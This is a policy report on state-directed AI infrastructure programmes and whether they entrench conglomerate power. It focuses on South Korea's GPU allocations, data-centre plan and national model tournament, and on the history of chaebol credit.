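# State-directed AI buildouts and the concentration of power in national conglomerates

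## What a state-directed AI buildout is and what it means to entrench power

A state-directed AI buildout is an expansion of AI infrastructure in which a government chooses the builders or supplies them with money, chips, land, electricity or legal exemptions. South Korea, China and the Gulf monarchies all have such programmes, and much of the help goes to a small number of large companies. Supporters see the programmes as a way to end dependence on American technology, while critics worry that they may give a few families, managers or rulers control over the national economy that nobody can later reduce. Assessing that concern requires defining "power" and "entrenched", because power takes several forms that need not increase together, and a company can be very large without being entrenched.

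### Compute, and why governments want it at home

Compute is processing capacity. In practice, it means specialised chips in data centres, which developers use to train an AI model and then to run it for users. The most common chip for this work is the GPU, and governments often state the size of a programme in GPUs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, treats the amount of compute, who owns it and who uses it as separate questions. This makes sense because a company can own chips that somebody else rents. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

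Governments give several reasons for wanting some AI under national control. Chatham House, a London think tank, found national security, economic growth, better public services and the protection of local languages and values in the strategies it reviewed, along with some hope of playing the United States and China against each other. A recurring fear is that American authorities can use the US CLOUD Act of 2018 to compel US-based companies to hand over data they hold abroad. S&P Global, a financial information company, points out that a vendor can also suspend or revoke a software licence, by choice or because a government forces it to. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), by Yew, Creasey and colleagues, recounts that one spur to build Korean models was an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 that treated the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as an open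 dispute.

What these governments want is usually called sovereign compute, meaning compute that a government funds, secures or reserves so that national users do not depend on foreign suppliers. Yew and colleagues borrow four meanings of "sovereign" from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority inside it, exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. Most of these concern a state's relations with the outside world. Effective authority inside the border concerns whether the state can govern, not how power is distributed among the firms and people it governs. A buildout could therefore achieve sovereignty in all four senses and still make the domestic balance of power worse.

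Chips are also of limited use to a country on their own. In the planning model in Singh and Sengupta's *Sovereign AI* (2025), a country's control over its AI models equals what it gains from direct spending on models plus θ × D × C. D is the country's data capacity and C its compute capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. In an invented example with θ at 0.5, raising compute from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.27 to model control if data capacity is 0.9, but only 0.03 if it is 0.1. The paper applies this model to countries. If something similar holds for companies, it would help explain why a ministry with scarce GPUs tends to favour big established firms, which already have the data.

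### The levers

A few governments provide most of the public money for these buildouts. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts 185 government-backed projects as of June 2026, 59 percent of which include infrastructure. The ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. However, these totals combine announced plans with money that governments have already spent.

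A government can buy GPUs and assign them to chosen users. It can lend at low rates or guarantee bank loans. It can also take shares in AI companies. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, for example, owns HUMAIN, the country's AI company. Land, electricity and permits may be worth as much as cash, and RCR Wireless' *Sovereign AI strategies are converging on bottleneck blueprints* describes how France used nuclear power, land and permitting to secure gigawatts of committed capacity. The state can also be the customer. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement is the lead sponsor of a $3.54 billion cloud, which Oracle operates on more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs.

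A state can also loosen the law. A legislature can suspend a rule on ownership, planning or mergers for a favoured sector, or a regulator can soften the rule for everyone. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 are closer to the second approach. They acknowledge the benefits of scale and global competitiveness, according to *EC Announces Wide-Ranging Reform of Merger Guidelines* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

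These levers differ in how long their effects last. Borrowers repay loans, and GPUs go out of date within some years. A shareholding lasts until its owner sells it. A legal exemption may cost the treasury nothing up front, so it is easy to miss in a budget. It can last until a legislature repeals it, possibly against the opposition of a company that has grown under it.

### The companies on the receiving end

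Many of the recipients belong to business groups, or conglomerates, which are legally separate companies under common control or tied by lasting shareholdings. Khanna and Yafeh (2007), in *Business Groups in Emerging Markets*, show that such groups are common outside the United States and Britain. In their samples from the 1990s, group members made up about a fifth of firms in Chile and about two-thirds in Indonesia. In South Korea, group members were 218 of 427 firms, and the median member was 3.9 times the size of the median independent firm.

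A chaebol, such as Hyundai, is a South Korean business group that its founding family controls. The zaibatsu were family-owned Japanese business groups that operated before 1945. The Mitsui family, for example, ran its group through a holding company. The keiretsu, which formed after the war, are groups of Japanese companies that have no controlling family and are linked by mutual shareholdings, a shared main bank or supply relations. A national champion is any company, private or state-owned, that a government favours so that it can lead a sector at home or compete abroad. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as the one that owns HUMAIN.

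These labels describe how companies are organised and don't imply wrongdoing. Khanna and Yafeh argue that groups sometimes do useful work by moving money and skilled people among their own companies where capital markets and training institutions are poor. They argue that groups also sometimes live off monopoly and political favours. They reach no general verdict, and think the answer varies by country, group and period.

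### Three relations of power

One power relation is between large conglomerates and other firms. A conglomerate with scarce compute can refuse it to rivals, overcharge them for it, or just use it to make better products.

Another is between owners and the people who live with their decisions: workers, citizens, and minority shareholders (outside investors who cannot outvote whoever is in control). In a control pyramid, a chain of companies each controlling the next, the family at the top controls assets worth far more than it has invested. The economists Randall Morck, Daniel Wolfenzon and Bernard Yeung suggest in the abstract of *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment, and Growth* that political influence may depend on what a person controls rather than what they own. If so, pyramids multiply political influence too.

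The remaining relation is between the government, or a ruler, and the conglomerates themselves, and a buildout can strengthen either side. A state that hands out GPUs can threaten to withhold the next batch, but it may find it hard to discipline a company if its AI strategy depends on that company alone.

A programme can change one of these relations without changing the others. Suppose a government gives a group 10,000 GPUs on condition that it rents half of them to start-ups at a fixed price. Rival firms may lose nothing, but the family that controls the group now runs another large subsidiary, partly at public expense. Or suppose a state fund buys a third of the same subsidiary and takes a veto over its plans. The government gains power relative to the family, while nothing changes for the start-ups. In China, a national champion can pull ahead of its competitors while the party-state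 gains more control over it. Talk of "concentrating power" in general tends to obscure these differences.

### Entrenchment is more than size

In this report, entrenchment means an advantage that lasts because its holders can use it to block the competition or reform that would end it. The sociologist Paul Starr, whom DiMaggio interviewed in *Democracy's Long Game*, uses the word more broadly and neutrally. He calls anything with a high barrier to reversal entrenched, including the rule of law and the American pension system, in contrast to ordinary politics, where the losers can try again. This report's definition is narrower because it also requires that the holders of the advantage maintain the barrier.

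That addition matters for AI because compute gives companies lasting advantages even when nobody is blocking competition. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. A company in this loop may stay ahead for years but might still lose quickly to a rival with a cheaper method. It becomes entrenched if it can keep the rival from getting chips, or keep parliament from changing the terms on which it gets its own chips. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose argument Akimitsu summarises in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), holds that a firm that dominates its market has the money and the motive to seek political influence, which then protects its dominance.

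The holders of entrenched power need not be a family. *Corporate Governance, Economic Entrenchment, and Growth* (2005), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research of work by Morck and two colleagues, includes Japan's professional managers and the French bureaucrats who ran state-controlled pyramids among the possible holders. The economists worry about a small elite that allocates a country's capital and that nobody can remove.

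In the formal model in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), political elites block economic development only when political competition is limited and their own power is under threat. They do not block it when competition is strong or when they are very secure. The absence of visible blocking is therefore weak evidence of how much power incumbents have, because they may be weak or so secure that they have no need to act. Assessing their power requires looking at what they could do if a challenger appeared.

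### Measuring concentration with four firms

Two numbers summarise how unequal a market is. The concentration ratio is the sum of the largest few firms' percentage shares. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share, which gives large shares disproportionate weight. It runs from near 0, for many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The middle row below comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

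| Shares of four firms (%) | Top-two ratio (%) | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 30, 30, 20, 20 | 60 | 2,600 | 3.8 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 80 | 5,200 | 1.9 |

A four-firm ratio would be 100 percent in every row, so it would not show the difference between them. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and even four equal firms exceed that threshold. Treating a GPU programme as a market is a stretch, but by this standard it would need at least six equal recipients to stay below the threshold.

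The index understates concentration if it counts firms in the same business group separately. If one family controls both a firm with 30 percent and a firm with 20 percent in the middle row, the real shares are 50, 30 and 20, and the index rises from 2,600 to 3,800 although no company has changed size.

The choice of market can change the result just as much. For cloud services, Akimitsu reports a three-firm ratio of 63 percent and an index of 1,410, below the American threshold. Among developers of frontier models, the index is near 500 if shares are counted by organisation and above 5,000 if they are counted by country. A high figure does not prove market power, since efficient firms also gain market share. The HHI covers only the relation between large groups and other firms. It does not measure how a family treats its minority shareholders, or whether a ministry directs a champion or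 the reverse.

### Compared with what?

A buildout is fairly compared with what the government could otherwise have done, because almost any buildout looks like concentration next to an imaginary country in which every firm has plenty of GPUs. There are at least three such alternatives.

A government that directs an AI buildout could have kept renting from foreign cloud and model companies. If a country's compute comes from three foreign clouds with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 3,400. If the government then builds up a domestic champion that takes a quarter of the market, and the foreign firms shrink in proportion, the index falls to about 2,540. Yet one company now holds all the domestically owned compute. Start-ups looking for GPUs have a fourth seller, but legislators now face a powerful local company in whose success ministers have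 a stake.

The resulting independence is also partial, and a national champion can dominate at home while depending on foreign companies. CNAS found that more than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, and that Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects.

Another option is a public facility. France's Adastra2, a €25 million addition to a national supercomputer, is open to academic and industry researchers through a national allocation system, and no private owner gains control of it. It is small by comparison with private buildouts. It has 112 accelerators, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the large cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. Public ownership also shifts power towards the agency that allocates computing time. *Commons-Governed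 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that compute is easy to meter and deny, so access is restricted by default and sharing it takes deliberate effort.

The government could instead spread the same support over more domestic recipients. For the models most national programmes are building, engineering does not seem to require just one or two winners. SK Telecom's consortium in South Korea trained a model with 519 billion parameters on at most 1,536 GPUs in about 73 days, according to CNAS. India's programme has 38,000 GPUs in use, according to the consultancy BCG, and it allocated 4,096 to a single Indian-language model. Differences between chips aside, a pool of 38,000 GPUs could support about two dozen runs like the South Korean one at once. The standard objection is that training needs many chips in one place, so small shares are useless to everyone. This is a strong objection for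 models at the world frontier, which need far more chips.

For a buildout to entrench power, several things have to happen, roughly in order. The government selects a few recipients. Cheap or guaranteed finance lets them grow faster than their own earnings would allow. They use their scale to shut out other firms when they could have supplied them. Control of the enlarged group stays with a family or a circle of managers who put up little of the money. The state directs the group to serve its rulers' ends, or comes to depend on it. Finally, economic weight brings enough political influence to stop anyone from undoing the arrangement. The sequence can stop at any step, as it did in some cases among the chaebol, the zaibatsu and keiretsu, China's champions and the Gulf's state companies.

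## How governments choose who receives the compute

South Korea is an unusually detailed example of how governments choose who receives compute, because its government has used several methods side by side since mid-2025. It bought GPUs and took bids from companies that wanted to host them, joined a purchasing plan with Nvidia that also covers the country's biggest groups, and named three companies to build a network of data centres. It also set up a tournament, with points and eliminations, to decide which developers should get help training a national AI model. Large groups received most of the hardware, though for reasons that differ between programmes, and in the tournament a start-up has so far outlasted Naver, the country's main search company.

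### Three channels for hardware

The South Korean government has the most control over the GPUs it bought itself, about 13,000 of them for 1.46 trillion won (around $1.1 billion), according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). After a month of public bidding, proposal assessments and site inspections in 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose three cloud providers to host them. NHN Cloud took 7,656 GPUs, Naver Cloud 3,056 and Kakao 2,424. Their shares of the hosted GPUs give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of about 4,280, far above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

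In this case the index is a poor guide to who can use the chips. The government owns 10,456 of them, or about 80 percent. Universities, research institutes and companies apply for time through a common online platform, and allocation depends on the quality of their proposals and on government priorities. Hosting 58 percent of the GPUs therefore gives NHN much less power over rival firms than owning them would. But the three hosts keep the remaining 2,680 GPUs for their own business. NHN's share is 1,536, as many as SK Telecom used to train its first tournament model.

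The Nvidia plan is about twenty times larger. Nvidia said in October 2025 that the South Korean government and major companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. According to TechRepublic's *South Korea’s AI Push Leans on Nvidia Infrastructure* (2026), more than 50,000 of these are for government-backed use at a National AI Computing Center and at Korean cloud and IT providers. Most of the other four-fifths are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. Purchasing power, rather than an official competition, seems to have determined these shares. It probably also helped that some of the buyers supply Nvidia. SK Hynix, part of the SK group, makes memory for Nvidia's systems.

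The largest channel is the data-centre plan that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented on 29 June 2026. In the first phase, SK is to build data centres able to draw 5 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at Ulsan and other regional sites, GS 2.4 GW around Donghae on the east coast, and Naver 1 GW at Sejong and elsewhere, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] AI 데이터센터 국가전략사업화 시동…인프라 생태계 전방위 육성*. A second phase, centred on SK, would raise SK's capacity to 15 GW and the national total to 18.4 GW by 2035. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, give 2029 as the date for the first 8.4 GW.

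Figures for the cost vary because they cover different projects. The ministry puts the three companies' first phase at about 550 trillion won, and both phases together at more than 1,000 trillion won. *South Korea AI investment* (Dina, 2026) reports $880 billion (1,350 trillion won) for a wider package, which includes 800 trillion won that Samsung and SK Hynix will spend on memory-chip factories. Without the factories, the package comes to 550 trillion won (roughly $360 billion at the same exchange rate), which matches the ministry's first-phase figure. Kan and his co-authors give $919 billion for the data centres, but that is closer to the value of the whole package.

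The treasury pays for very little of this. The science ministry's budget proposal for 2027 includes 796 billion won for data centres, robotics and AI chips combined, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is under 0.2 percent of what the three builders plan to spend. The state contributes mainly through legislation. In May 2026 the National Assembly passed a special act on AI data centres that combines their permits into one procedure, sets a time limit on decisions, relaxes building standards and gives sites outside the capital region special treatment when officials assess their effect on the power grid. A company gains from these rules in proportion to what it builds, so the act can help SK most without naming it. A council of software associations welcomed the plan but asked for support that would let small firms and start-ups take a real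 part in it.

According to Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026), GS broke ground on the first 1.2 GW of its Donghae site in late November 2026, with President Lee Jae Myung attending, and expects that portion to be fully operational in 2029. To keep the national plan on schedule, GS would have to finish the other 1.2 GW by 2029 as well.

### How concentrated the planned capacity is

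The HHI for the first phase is 59.5² + 28.6² + 11.9² ≈ 4,500. If SK then builds all of the further 10 GW, its share rises to 81.5 percent and the HHI to about 6,850.

| Phase | SK | GS | Naver | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 8.4 GW | 5 GW | 2.4 GW | 1 GW | 4,500 | 2.2 |
| Both phases, 18.4 GW | 15 GW | 2.4 GW | 1 GW | 6,850 | 1.5 |

The second row depends on what "centred on SK" turns out to mean. If a new company built half of the extra 10 GW, the index would be about 3,890, lower than in the first phase. Both rows cover only the data centres in the plan, not the whole Korean market. They exclude, for example, existing data centres and the AI factory with more than 50,000 GPUs that Samsung is reportedly planning.

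Builders also may not control the use of all the capacity they build. Kan and his co-authors expect them to sell much of it to the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose SK leased 3 of its first 5 GW to two foreign labs in equal parts, and the builders used everything else themselves. The index would fall from 4,500 to about 2,160 if calculated by user rather than by builder, and SK would use less capacity than GS. Korean start-ups would gain nothing from that fall, because the leased capacity, though located in Korea, would serve foreign labs.

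SK would still have some power as the landlord. It would collect the rent, hold the permits and grid connections, and choose the next tenant when a lease ran out. If the government later wanted more compute for Korean models, it would have to negotiate with SK, unless the original permits had reserved some. The HHI of builders is therefore a rough measure of bargaining power over future capacity, though it poorly reflects who can train a model this year.

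### The tournament, round by round

The ministry announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. The project aimed to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading foundation models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government decided to start with five teams rather than pick one national champion. It would compare the teams roughly every six months, drop the weakest and give that team's resources to the others, cutting the field to four teams, then three, then two.

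Kan and colleagues trace the early rounds. Fifteen consortia applied, ten passed a document review, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, a subsidiary of the game company NCSoft. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three teams to use. It also spent about $45 million on data, most of which all the teams shared. Each team got about $2 million to buy more data and an offer of about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted.

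Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) counted for 40 percent of the first-round score, expert review for 35 percent and user trials for 25 percent. NC AI came last and left the contest. The ministry then disqualified Naver because its model used image and sound encoders from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders are separate neural networks that turn pictures or recordings into a form the language model can process. The rules on open-source parts had been unclear, and the government decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate it.

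That left the contest one team short. The ministry held an extra selection and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up that had split from the AI software company Moreh in February 2025. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* reports, from documents submitted to parliament, that five of the eight judges for this selection had sat on earlier panels, and that three of those five had judged the round that removed Naver and NC AI.

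The four teams released their new models in July 2026, and on 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. The ministry published the full scores nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists them.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Expert review (35) | User trials (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
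| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had fewer than 30 employees, $17 million in funding and 768 GPUs. Kan and colleagues estimate that it spent about $15 million on compute for its model, including experiments, and call the result the best open model from outside China. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice-minister of science, acknowledged the strong benchmark results. He said Motif had rated lower than its competitors for usability, which carried considerable weight, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Motif at first accepted the decision, then filed an objection while ruling out a return for the third round.

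### Whether the scoring favoured large firms

Kan and colleagues argue that parts of the expert review, such as "ecosystem impact", were bound to benefit companies like LG and SK Telecom. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that the ten outside experts could award 15 of their 35 points for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute. The objection is reasonable, because a telephone company with millions of customers can promise more impact than a start-up can.

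Judging by the published scores, Motif lost its place more because of the users' marks than because of the experts' views on its prospects. Without the expert review, Motif would still have come last, with 38.7 points out of 65 against LG's 39.5. Without the user trials, it would have come second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated.

Most of the user marks came from 49 heads of AI start-ups, who had no obvious reason to prefer a chaebol. The rest came from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry drew at random within quotas for age and sex. None of the trials were blind, and Kan and colleagues suspect that famous names had an advantage. If so, the advantage was probably small, because Upstage is a start-up too and its user score was only one point below SK Telecom's and four above Motif's. Upstage may be better known than Motif, though, so reputation could still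 have had some effect. The software around a model could also have affected the scores. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean information company, notes in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) that usability can vary with the interface and external tools as well as with the model.

The benchmark scoring also hurt Motif in a less visible way. The ministry took 25 of the 40 benchmark points from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international composite of tests, and seems to have converted index scores to points proportionally. Motif's 47.4 on the index (유, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*) became 11.9 points. A ten-point lead on the index was worth only 2.5 points in the contest, although Kan and colleagues say that a gap of that size has almost always meant a step change in capability. The other 15 points came from a government agency's own benchmark,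 which barely separated the teams, with a top score of 13.4 and an average of 13.05. Benchmarks would have had to make up about 55 percent of the total for Motif to overtake LG, assuming the expert and user marks kept the same weights relative to each other.

There are respectable reasons to limit the weight of global benchmarks. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argues that a sovereign model has to suit Korean industry, language, culture and security needs, which these benchmarks do not measure well. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use an external index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30 percent of the total score, so that public money is not spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. But he also wants officials to measure usability with reproducible figures such as response time and serving cost, which the August trials apparently did not do. The ministry says that it settled the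 criteria in repeated consultations with the teams, and that none of them objected to the final version before the evaluation.

The evidence for a bias towards large companies is fairly weak. Naver was eliminated under a technical rule and NC AI on points, and Upstage finished ahead of LG without coming first in any category. However, the criteria seem to favour companies that can get a model to many users. Upstage now plans to do that through the web portal Daum (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

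The elimination format worries me less for its bias than for its harshness. 

Motif lost all support over a gap of 3.2 points out of 100, while the three surviving teams are to receive more of Nvidia's B200 GPUs (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). Ryu himself described the gaps between the teams as very small. When each round decides who has compute for the next, a close call or a judging error grows into a lasting difference. Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave the country to find capital and GPUs.

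### From the tournament to one large investment

The third round is under way, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. By then the main prize may be a separate frontier AI programme, for which the government has proposed 4.7 trillion won of public investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that about 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion would pay for training data. By comparison, each tournament team gets about 1,000 GPUs.

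Ryu justifies the new programme by arguing that spreading resources over competing teams, even with more GPUs for each, will not close the gap with the leading models. He says the companies and experts the ministry consulted broadly agreed. The goal is a model close to the best Chinese open models, because he considers it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the American companies. He made these remarks in a question-and-answer session reported in 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*.

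The ministry first considered giving the programme to the tournament's two winners. Bae told parliament on 23 October that it changed course because a jump from 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism. It decided to hold an open tender and to buy equity instead of giving grants, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the full cost at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors, and warned that a company with that much capital could become a monopoly by privilege. He also complained that the ministry had not handed over documents showing how the programme began.

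An open tender treats applicants more equally than a direct award, but its terms can still favour some of them. Participants have to match the public money with private money, and 11 trillion won is roughly $7 billion. Ryu promises start-ups a fair chance, but a company like Motif, with $17 million behind it, could take part only if a much richer partner or a group of investors joined it, and that partner would probably want control. Ryu is also considering some form of preference for the two tournament winners, so the August result would influence selection for a programme ten times the size.

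The ministry planned to open the tender as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget and to choose the recipient around February, according to 이 (2026) in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. When parliament passed the budget on 2 December, it cut spending from the new Future Response Fund, the intended source of the 4.7 trillion won, from 45.4 to 39 trillion won, according to 조 (2026) in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. It also reduced the share of the fund that the government can reallocate on its own from 30 to 20 percent.

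### The same groups in several programmes

In August 2026 the ministry also chose consortia led by Kakao and the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT to run a free AI service for the whole population. It proposed spending 250 billion won on the service in 2027, enough to rent about 2,000 GPUs and serve 10 million people a day.

| Programme | Main corporate recipients | How they got in |
|---|---|---|
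| State-bought GPUs | NHN Cloud, Naver Cloud, Kakao | Public bidding |
| Nvidia plan | Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor, Naver | Mostly their own purchases |
| Data-centre plan | SK, GS, Naver | Named in the ministry's plan |
| Model tournament, third round | SK Telecom, LG, Upstage | Scored elimination |
| Public AI service | Kakao, SK Telecom, KT | Selection of consortia |

SK appears in four of the table's five rows, and Naver appears in three even though it lost its place in the tournament. Upstage, which has reached the tournament's last three, appears in only one. Advantages can add up across programmes, and an official who runs one programme fairly has little reason to ask what an applicant has already won in another. SK could end up with the country's largest data centres, one of the two officially supported models and a public service that brings users to that model.

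### The case for choosing large firms

A country of South Korea's size arguably has to rely on its conglomerates for infrastructure. The science ministry's 9.4 trillion won for AI in 2027 is 57 percent of the government's AI spending, which implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. The first phase of the data-centre plan costs more than thirty times that total. Few Korean companies, and no start-ups, can raise that much.

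Besides money, a data centre of a gigawatt or more needs land, a grid connection and a reliable supply of electricity. GS chose Donghae partly because the region generates plenty of power. Chips may be even harder to secure. Kan and colleagues consider capital an easier problem for South Korea than chips, because no Korean company makes accelerators that match Nvidia's in scale and software. They think closer ties between Nvidia and its Korean memory suppliers should help the country plan for and install the newest systems, though Nvidia has announced no guaranteed volumes. This favours SK because it supplies Nvidia with memory, which has little to do with political connections. Kan and colleagues also judge the construction timetable aggressive but achievable, and have identified three active sites with a combined 4.4 GW.

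The argument from scale is weaker for training models. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, says that a much larger model was a necessary strategic choice because small models cannot close the gap with the global technology companies. Yet Motif and Upstage both scored higher on benchmarks than LG and SK Telecom with models less than half the size. These results show that a government can't infer a company's ability to train a good model from the size of its corporate group. They don't prove that a small team could reach the next level of performance, and the leading models keep improving.

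Supporters also point to the risk of losing access to foreign models. Kan and colleagues cite a temporary American government ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and delays to two OpenAI models, and think it plausible that both companies will eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable systems. Open models are only a partial substitute, because their developers can stop releasing them and some licences are already tightening. Under the terms for Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, a business that earns more than $20 million a year by serving models must negotiate a separate agreement. A country that trains its own model and runs it on its own GPUs is safer from such decisions.

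This is a good reason to have domestic capacity, but it doesn't settle how many companies should hold it. A country that fears depending on two or three foreign suppliers also has some reason to avoid depending on one domestic supplier. Domestic capacity is incomplete protection, because nearly all the planned hardware comes from Nvidia, and an American restriction on chips would affect SK and a start-up alike. Data centres on Korean soil don't help much in an emergency if foreign labs have leased them for years ahead.

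The argument from capital is also somewhat weaker when the state supplies much of the capital. In November 2026 a state investment fund, the National Growth Fund, approved a 2.2 trillion won financing package for HMG AI Factory, a company that Hyundai Motor Group set up to buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to group companies such as Hyundai and Kia. Hyundai affiliates put in 225 billion won, about a tenth of the total and just over half of the equity. Public money covers 55 percent, as 216 billion won of equity and 1 trillion won of low-interest loans, and private lenders provide the rest, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026). That public contribution of about 1.2 trillion won is not far below the 1.46 trillion won that the government spent on its own 13,000 GPUs. Its real cost is lower, because the state can expect to recover the loans and may profit from its shares.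 But universities and start-ups can apply to use the GPUs the government bought, whereas Hyundai's GPUs are for its own group companies.

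## How cheap credit and implicit guarantees built the chaebol

The public loans behind Hyundai's GPU venture have a long precedent. From 1961 the South Korean government decided which companies could borrow cheaply, and several of the groups it favoured grew into the largest chaebol. The policy probably sped up industrialisation, but it also left these groups with so much debt, and so many ties to the banks, that lenders came to expect the state to rescue the groups.

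### How the state controlled credit

General Park Chung-hee's military government ended private ownership of the banks in 1961, on the grounds that it was part of the illicit wealth of the previous era. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) reports that the state still held controlling stakes of 35 to 60 percent in the 1970s. A 1962 law also required companies to get approval to borrow abroad. Once a loan was approved, a state-controlled bank guaranteed it, so the foreign lender did not have to worry about whether the company would survive.

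These foreign loans were far cheaper than borrowing at home. Manufacturers signed 369 of them between 1973 and 1979, with an average term of six years and interest rate of 9 percent. Korean banks paid depositors around 20 percent in the 1970s, and lenders in the informal "curb" market charged 30 to 40 percent. Only about 9 percent of the firms in Choi and Levchenko's data ever received a foreign loan, but the loans totaled 17 percent of Korea's 1972 GDP.

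The government directed domestic lending too. "Policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit. Banks made these loans for purposes the government chose, and the central bank refinanced them at a preferential rate. Their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below those of benchmark loans, according to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025).

Many companies still had to borrow on the curb market, and in August 1972 the government intervened there too, rescuing indebted companies at their lenders' expense. A decree by President Park cancelled the companies' existing contracts with curb lenders, capped interest on these debts at 8 percent and let lenders exchange them for shares. The debts companies reported under the decree equalled 30 percent of domestic credit.

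### What a cheap loan is worth

If a ministry arranges for a company to borrow 100 billion won at 10 percent when the market rate is 20 percent, the company saves 10 billion won in interest every year. If it repays the principal after five years, those savings, discounted at the market rate, are worth about 30 billion won on the day it signs. The loan is therefore worth about as much to the company as a cash grant of that size, but no grant appears in the budget. The formula for the value of the subsidy is L × (m − r) × [1 − (1 + m)^−n] / m, where L is the loan, m the market rate, r the subsidised rate and n the number of years.

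Inflation made borrowing cheaper still. Prices in South Korea rose by an average of 14.5 percent a year over the period of the foreign loans. A company that borrowed 100 won for a year at 10 percent repaid 110 won, which bought as much as 96 won had at the start. Inflation also helps explain why economists disagree about the real cost of foreign loans. Choi and Levchenko put it at about 1 percent, because they subtract American inflation from a dollar interest rate. Alice Amsden, who spent almost ten years studying South Korean and Taiwanese companies, calls it consistently negative in *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990). Her description fits a borrower who sold goods at rising Korean prices and repaid dollars at a fixed exchange rate.

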